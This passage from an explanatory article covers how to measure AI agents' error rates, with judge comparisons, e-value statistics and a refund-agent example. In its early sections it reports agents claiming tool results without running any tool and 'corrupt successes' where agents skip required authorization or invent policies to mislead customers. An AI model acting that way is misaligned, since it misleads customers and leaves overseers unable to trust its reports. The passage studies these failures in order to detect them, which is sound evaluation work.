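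|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 |
| Majority of three judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as the only judge | 51.4% | 56.0% | 4.6 |

GPT-4o-mini's estimate of the error rate was only one point too low on the original runs, so a company that checked it on those runs would have had good reason to trust it. But the judge's bias changed when the agents got worse, and it detected only about a fifth of the increase in the error rate. In the runs where the altered call went through and no call was rejected, the program found an increase of 44.7 points. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong result and repeat the call correctly.

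Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. This happened largely because the software that ran the agents let a model write a tool call and a final answer in one reply, then accepted the answer without running the tool. Models such as GPT-4o never did this. The rates describe these models in this software and would probably be lower in a better-designed system. This kind of false success is easy to find in a log. The retailer could flag every confirmation that doesn't follow a successful call to the payment tool, without using a judge.

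### Right results reached the wrong way

Some agents reach the correct final state but break rules or mislead the customer on the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. For example, an agent might make the right booking change without the required authorization, or give a customer the right refund but invent a policy to explain it. The database check counts such runs as successes, so none of them are false successes.

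The researchers tested three agents on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. GPT-5 then judged each run on six conditions. It checked whether the agent followed policy, described policy correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs violated at least one condition. Counting those runs as failures changes the error rates as follows:

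| Agent | Retail, result only | Retail, result and procedure | Airline, result only | Airline, result and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 42% | 40% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 39% | 73% | 52% | 70% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 32% | 84% | 60% | 91% |

In retail, Mistral-Large-3 does better than Kimi-K2-Thinking if only the result counts and worse if the procedure counts too. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 corrupt successes that the judge found in the airline runs and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but the review didn't measure how many violations it missed, so the true rates could be higher. The measure also weights all violations equally, so a misdescribed rule that changed nothing for the customer counts as much as a skipped authorization.

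Which error rate matters depends on the decision. To work out how many customers are still waiting for money, the retailer needs the 12% failure rate, which is based on results. To decide whether to let the agent handle larger refunds, it also needs to know how often the agent skips identity checks, because a skipped check that does no harm with an honest customer would let a thief collect a refund. Suppose the agent skipped the check in 880 of its 8,800 successful runs, or 8.8% of all runs. Reporting that rate separately from the 12% is more informative than reporting a combined 20.8%, which could stay the same while one problem replaced the other.

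An agent can also do everything correctly and the customer still gets nothing. For this reason, Rosset and colleagues score process and outcome separately, and don't lower the process score for obstacles such as a login page for which the agent has no password. If the payment processor is down for a day, the refund agent's outcome error rate should rise, but a retailer comparing two versions of the agent might exclude the runs affected by the outage.

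### Checking the state of the environment

Judges that only read a run can't obtain missing evidence, as *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out. One remedy is to let the judge use tools to inspect the database, files or application that the agent was supposed to change. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested this on 516 runs involving web searches, data systems and office software. For the data and office tasks, they repeated the agent's recorded actions to recreate the final state. They scored the judges with F1, which combines how many of the judge's passes are correct with how many real successes it passes:

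| Judge | F1, reading only | F1, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 61 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64 | 77 |

Access to tools added about 13 points for both models tested, enough to put GPT-5 mini with tools well ahead of the larger GPT-5 without them. The gain was largest for presentations, at 25 to 31 points, and smallest for databases, at 2 to 6. Giving the judges more time to reason did not consistently help. A judge with access to the final state must still decide what to inspect and recognize whether it is correct.

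A fixed program avoids some of these mistakes if someone can specify the correct state in advance, but specifications contain errors too. Gurram found that the stored solution contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, and had to derive the correct actions from the requests. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks in a benchmark for web agents, repaired faulty checks, and added checks of the website's data for tasks that change that data. For the agent tested, these repairs reduced the number of successes wrongly marked as failures by about 11%. Checks can also be too narrow, like those in Khurdi's experiments that missed damage outside the fields named in the task.

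A deployed agent rarely comes with a specification of the correct final state for each request, but software can find false successes without one by comparing the agent's claim with the record. If the payment processor sent the retailer a daily file of refunds, a program could look for a payment matching each of the 9,400 confirmations and find the 600 that have none. It would have to wait until pending payments had cleared, or it would count slow refunds as failures. It would miss any refund that the agent paid as promised but should have refused.

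When another company holds the record and won't share it in bulk, the retailer has to go back to looking up a sample by hand. Some tasks, such as advising a customer which product to buy or summarizing research for a manager, may leave no record to look up. The agent's claim to have finished such a task can be true even when the advice or summary is wrong.

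## Evaluating decisions whose correctness is never observed

For some of an agent's decisions, neither a record nor an expert could supply a label. Suppose the retailer has a second agent improve its website, and that agent redesigns the checkout page. The redesign was a good decision if it raised the share of shoppers who complete their purchase. That share is an average over everyone who might use the page, but the retailer sees only those who came. An experiment that shows the old page to some shoppers and the new one to others gives noisy and often inconclusive evidence about whether the redesign raised that share.

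In *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) developed a way to estimate how many of an agent's decisions were right without any true labels. Prediction-powered inference cannot do this because it needs at least a few.

### Decisions as hypotheses

The method treats "this decision was correct" as a hypothesis. Decision i has a hidden label θᵢ, which is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. For M decisions, the agent's quality is

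quality = c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + c_Mθ_M

where the analyst chooses the weights c. If every weight is 1/M, the quality is the share of correct decisions, and one minus that share is an error rate per decision rather than per run.

The analyst also has to define "correct". In one of the paper's examples, a change to an app is correct if it raises average user engagement by at least 10% without causing more crashes. The example gives adopted changes a weight of 1 and reverted changes a weight of 0, so the weighted average is the share of adopted changes that were correct. This can differ greatly from the share of all proposed changes that were correct. If an agent proposes 100 changes, of which 40 are correct, and keeps 50, of which 35 are correct, the first share is 70% and the second is 40%.

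### E-values as evidence

The evidence about each decision is an e-value, a number that is computed from data, is never negative, and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, interpret it as the money a gambler has after betting $1 against the hypothesis, as in the imaginary bets used for audits. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value is 20 or more at most 5% of the time.

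The hypothesis here is that the decision was correct, so a large e-value is evidence that it was wrong, but a small one is not necessarily evidence that it was right. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, point out that a gambler who bets nothing always keeps $1, even if the hypothesis is false. Cho and colleagues therefore compute a second e-value, ē, for the hypothesis that the decision was wrong, so that a large ē is evidence that it was correct.

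For the checkout page, the retailer could compare one shopper on each page at a time and multiply e by these factors:

| Shopper on new page | Shopper on old page | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Buys | Leaves | 0.64 |
| Leaves | Buys | 1.44 |
| Both buy or both leave | | 0.96 |

Each factor is the probability of the result if 40% of shoppers buy on the new page and 60% on the old one, divided by its probability if half buy on each. If half do buy on each page, the factors average exactly 1. If the new page is at least as good as the old one, they average at most 1. If 40% buy on the new page and 60% on the old one, e typically reaches 20 after roughly 75 pairs of shoppers.

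The retailer will want to stop the experiment early if the new page is losing sales. Stopping for that reason can invalidate an ordinary confidence interval or a p-value, which is the chance of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang (2024) note in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that a researcher who keeps collecting data until the p-value falls below 0.05 will typically reach that threshold eventually, even if the hypothesis is true.

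A running product of e-values stays valid no matter when someone decides to stop. If the null hypothesis is true, each new factor averages at most 1 given everything that has already happened, so no stopping rule can raise the product's average above 1. As with the confidence sequences used in audits, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. Chugg and colleagues warn that not every series of e-values has this guarantee. If each e-value is valid only at its own fixed time, someone could invalidate the result by stopping when the value happens to be large.

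Stopping early can also save a lot of data. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, the task is to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. This takes 280 flips if the number is fixed in advance. A test that multiplies together the evidence from each flip, and stops once the combined evidence is strong enough, takes about 140 on average.

Agents also choose each action based on earlier results, so the evidence about different decisions is seldom independent. The average of several e-values is still an e-value, however strongly they depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Their product is guaranteed to be an e-value only if they are independent or if each is valid given the earlier ones.

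### An upper bound on the share of correct decisions

With one e-value per decision, a simple upper bound on the share of correct decisions is

sum over decisions of max(1/M − wᵢ(eᵢ − 1), 0)

The analyst sets each weight wᵢ before seeing eᵢ. If decision i was correct, eᵢ averages at most 1, so the decision's term averages at least 1/M, the amount a correct decision adds to the true share. If the decision was wrong, it adds nothing to the true share, and its term cannot be negative. The sum therefore averages at least the true share.

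Here is the calculation for four decisions with every weight set to 1/4. The last column gives an older estimate for comparison:

| Decision | e-value | 1/4 − (e − 1)/4 | Added to the bound | Added to the older estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **0.625** | **1** |

The bound on the share of correct decisions is 62.5%, so the estimated error rate is at least 37.5%.

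The older estimate comes from *A direct approach to false discovery rates* (Storey, 2002), which estimates the share of M tested hypotheses that are true. A true hypothesis has a p-value above a cutoff λ with probability at least 1 − λ, so the number of p-values above λ divided by M(1 − λ) is, on average, at least the share of true hypotheses. Converting the four e-values to p-values with min(1, 1/e) gives 1, 0.2, 0.33 and 1. With λ = 0.5, two of them are above the cutoff, so the estimate is 2/(4 × 0.5) = 1, which doesn't rule out any share of true hypotheses.

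Cho and colleagues proved that if every weight is λ/(M(1 − λ)), which is 1/4 here, their bound is never higher than this estimate. The older method gives full credit to every decision whose e-value is below the cutoff, while the new one gradually reduces the credit as the e-value rises. But the proof covers only p-values converted from e-values, and the conversion loses information. A retailer with ordinary p-values from fixed-size experiments might do better with Storey's method. That method was designed for independent p-values, though *Estimation of Proportion of Null Hypotheses Under Dependence* (2024) explains that its results also hold under weak dependence.

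The new bound holds on average but can fail in a single sample. Suppose all four decisions were correct and each e-value is independently 0 or 2 with equal probability. Each term is then 0.5 or 0, respectively, and the bound averages 1, the true share of correct decisions. But about 31% of the time, at most one e-value is 0, and the bound is 0.5 or less. A result of 0.625 therefore doesn't justify 95% confidence, or any other stated level, that at most 62.5% of the decisions were correct.

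If an analyst chose the weights after seeing the e-values, the guarantee would no longer hold even on average. In this example, the analyst could ignore every e-value of 0 and keep a weight of 1/4 for every e-value of 2. The terms would then be 0.25 or 0, and the bound would average 0.5 when the true share is 1.

The second set of e-values gives a lower bound in the same way:

sum over decisions of min(1/M, wᵢ(ēᵢ − 1))

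If the four values of ē are 5, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and the weights are 1/16, the lower bound is about 16%. With weights of 1/4 it would be −10%, which is useless. Cho and colleagues proved that a fuller version of their method, which combines both e-values and updates the weights as evidence arrives, can get arbitrarily close to the best possible bounds. Finding the ideal weights would require knowing in advance how the evidence will behave, so they simulate how each experiment might continue and choose weights that work well in the simulations. If the simulations are poor, the bounds are wider but still valid.

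### Confidence sets

A statement that holds with 90% probability requires a separate calculation. In the simplest version, the analyst considers every possible list that marks each decision right or wrong. For each list, the analyst takes a single average over all the decisions, using e for those marked right and ē for those marked wrong, and rejects the list if the average is at least 10. The confidence set consists of the shares of correct decisions in the remaining lists.

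For the four decisions above, the list that marks all of them right has an average e-value of (0.5 + 5 + 3 + 1)/4, or about 2.4. This is too low to rule the list out, so the 90% confidence set includes 100%, although the upper bound was 62.5%. The e-values would have to add up to 40 to rule out four correct decisions.

Agents that react to evidence create a further difficulty, because an apparent problem with one decision can lead to a bad decision later. In an example from the paper, an agent makes a good change, but one time in ten a false alarm makes the change look harmful, and the agent responds with a "fix" that is harmful. If the analyst weights the evidence differently for each list, a supposed 90% confidence set can miss the true number of correct decisions 14.5% of the time. Using the same weights for every list reduces this to 4.5%, so the full method requires shared weights.

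### Two coding agents and a Python library

The paper's case study compares Claude Opus 5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model worked through 50 sessions on NetworkX, an open-source Python library for analyzing networks. In each session, the model had to make one small change to speed up the code and run unit tests to check that the code behaved as before. Later sessions started from the code that earlier ones had left. A change counted as correct if it reduced the geometric mean runtime by at least a chosen percentage from the previous version.

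The researchers timed the old and new versions one after the other on a random network that the agent had never seen, then repeated this with new networks. After the first ten comparisons, they checked the evidence every five comparisons and stopped when either e-value reached 100 or they had made 150 comparisons. Both versions produced the same output every time.

For a minimum speedup of 5%, the lower bound for Opus was about 15% of changes and the upper bound for Haiku was 11%. Opus also had the higher estimated share at every other threshold. But the bounds hold on average, and each model worked through the task only once, so the four-point gap is suggestive rather than conclusive. Cho and colleagues use the 90% confidence sets to make a more modest claim. Both models' sets excluded zero even for a minimum speedup of 10%, which is evidence that each model made at least some substantial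 improvements. The 90% coverage applies to each combination of model and threshold separately.

An upper bound of 11% implies an error rate of at least 89% for Haiku, but only by a strict standard that counts a 4% speedup as an error. The standard also depends on the order of the changes, since an agent that finds the easy improvements early leaves fewer for its later sessions. The guarantee is exact if the logarithms of the runtime ratios are independent and normally distributed, and approximate otherwise.

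The study also avoided some difficulties of a live deployment. Both agents finished all their sessions before the researchers took any of these measurements, so neither could react to a false alarm. Timing code also takes few resources. By contrast, an ordinary experiment needs about 15,000 shoppers on each version of a page to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in purchases from 10% to 11% of shoppers. Testing 50 such changes would take about 1.5 million shoppers.

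### Reverted changes, repeat contacts and complaints

Companies that can't run such experiments often count later signs of trouble, such as reverted changes. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 changes, 40 of them harmful. Engineers revert 15 of the harmful changes, and 3 of the others because priorities have changed. The revert rate is 18%, less than half the true error rate. If the engineers watch more closely and revert 30 of the harmful changes, the rate rises to 33%, even though the agent is no worse.

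For the refund agent, the retailer could count customers who contact it again after a confirmation. Suppose 60% of the 600 customers with false confirmations do so, and 5% of the 8,800 who received their refunds do so about something else. That makes 360 contacts from the first group and 440 from the second. Counting all 800 as failures, together with the 600 failures the agent admitted, gives an error rate of 14%, fairly close to the true 12%. But 440 of those 800 customers had received their refunds, and the estimate is close only because the 240 false confirmations that customers never reported partly offset them. The Rogan–Gladen correction would recover the 12%, but the retailer would have to look up payments to learn the 60% and 5% contact rates.

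Recent runs look better than they are because customers take time to get in touch. If only a fifth of the 360 customers do so within a week, last week's runs will show 72 contacts, while runs from several months ago will show nearly all 360. A manager who plots these figures every week will see an apparent improvement each time. Comparing runs at the same age, for example 30 days after each confirmation, avoids this, but the result arrives a month late. Dividing the 72 early contacts by one fifth gives a faster estimate, but it is right only if customers still take as long to notice as they did before.

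Customers also complain about some errors more than others, and those who receive too much money may never complain. Suppose 200 of the 600 false confirmations involve large refunds, and customers complain about half of these but only 5% of the other 400. The retailer receives 120 complaints. A new version of the agent then makes 100 false confirmations of large refunds and 700 of small ones. If customers complain at the same rates, complaints fall to 85, although false confirmations have risen from 600 to 800.

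Complaints can still give a lower bound on the failure rate. If employees confirm that all 120 complaints are justified, adding them to the 600 admitted failures shows that at least 7.2% of runs failed.

Assigning customers at random to the old or new version of the agent removes some of these biases. Both groups then contain similar customers, and the retailer can compare repeat contacts over the same length of time after each conversation, using e-values if it wants to stop the experiment early. However, the experiment tests only whether the new version reduces repeat contacts, so a version that left the phone number out of its confirmations might pass easily without paying more refunds. Random assignment would not correct the comparison of complaints either, because more of the new version's failures involve small refunds, which customers seldom report. The retailer can compare refunds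 directly by looking up payments for a random sample from each group, but no such lookup exists for the redesigned checkout page.
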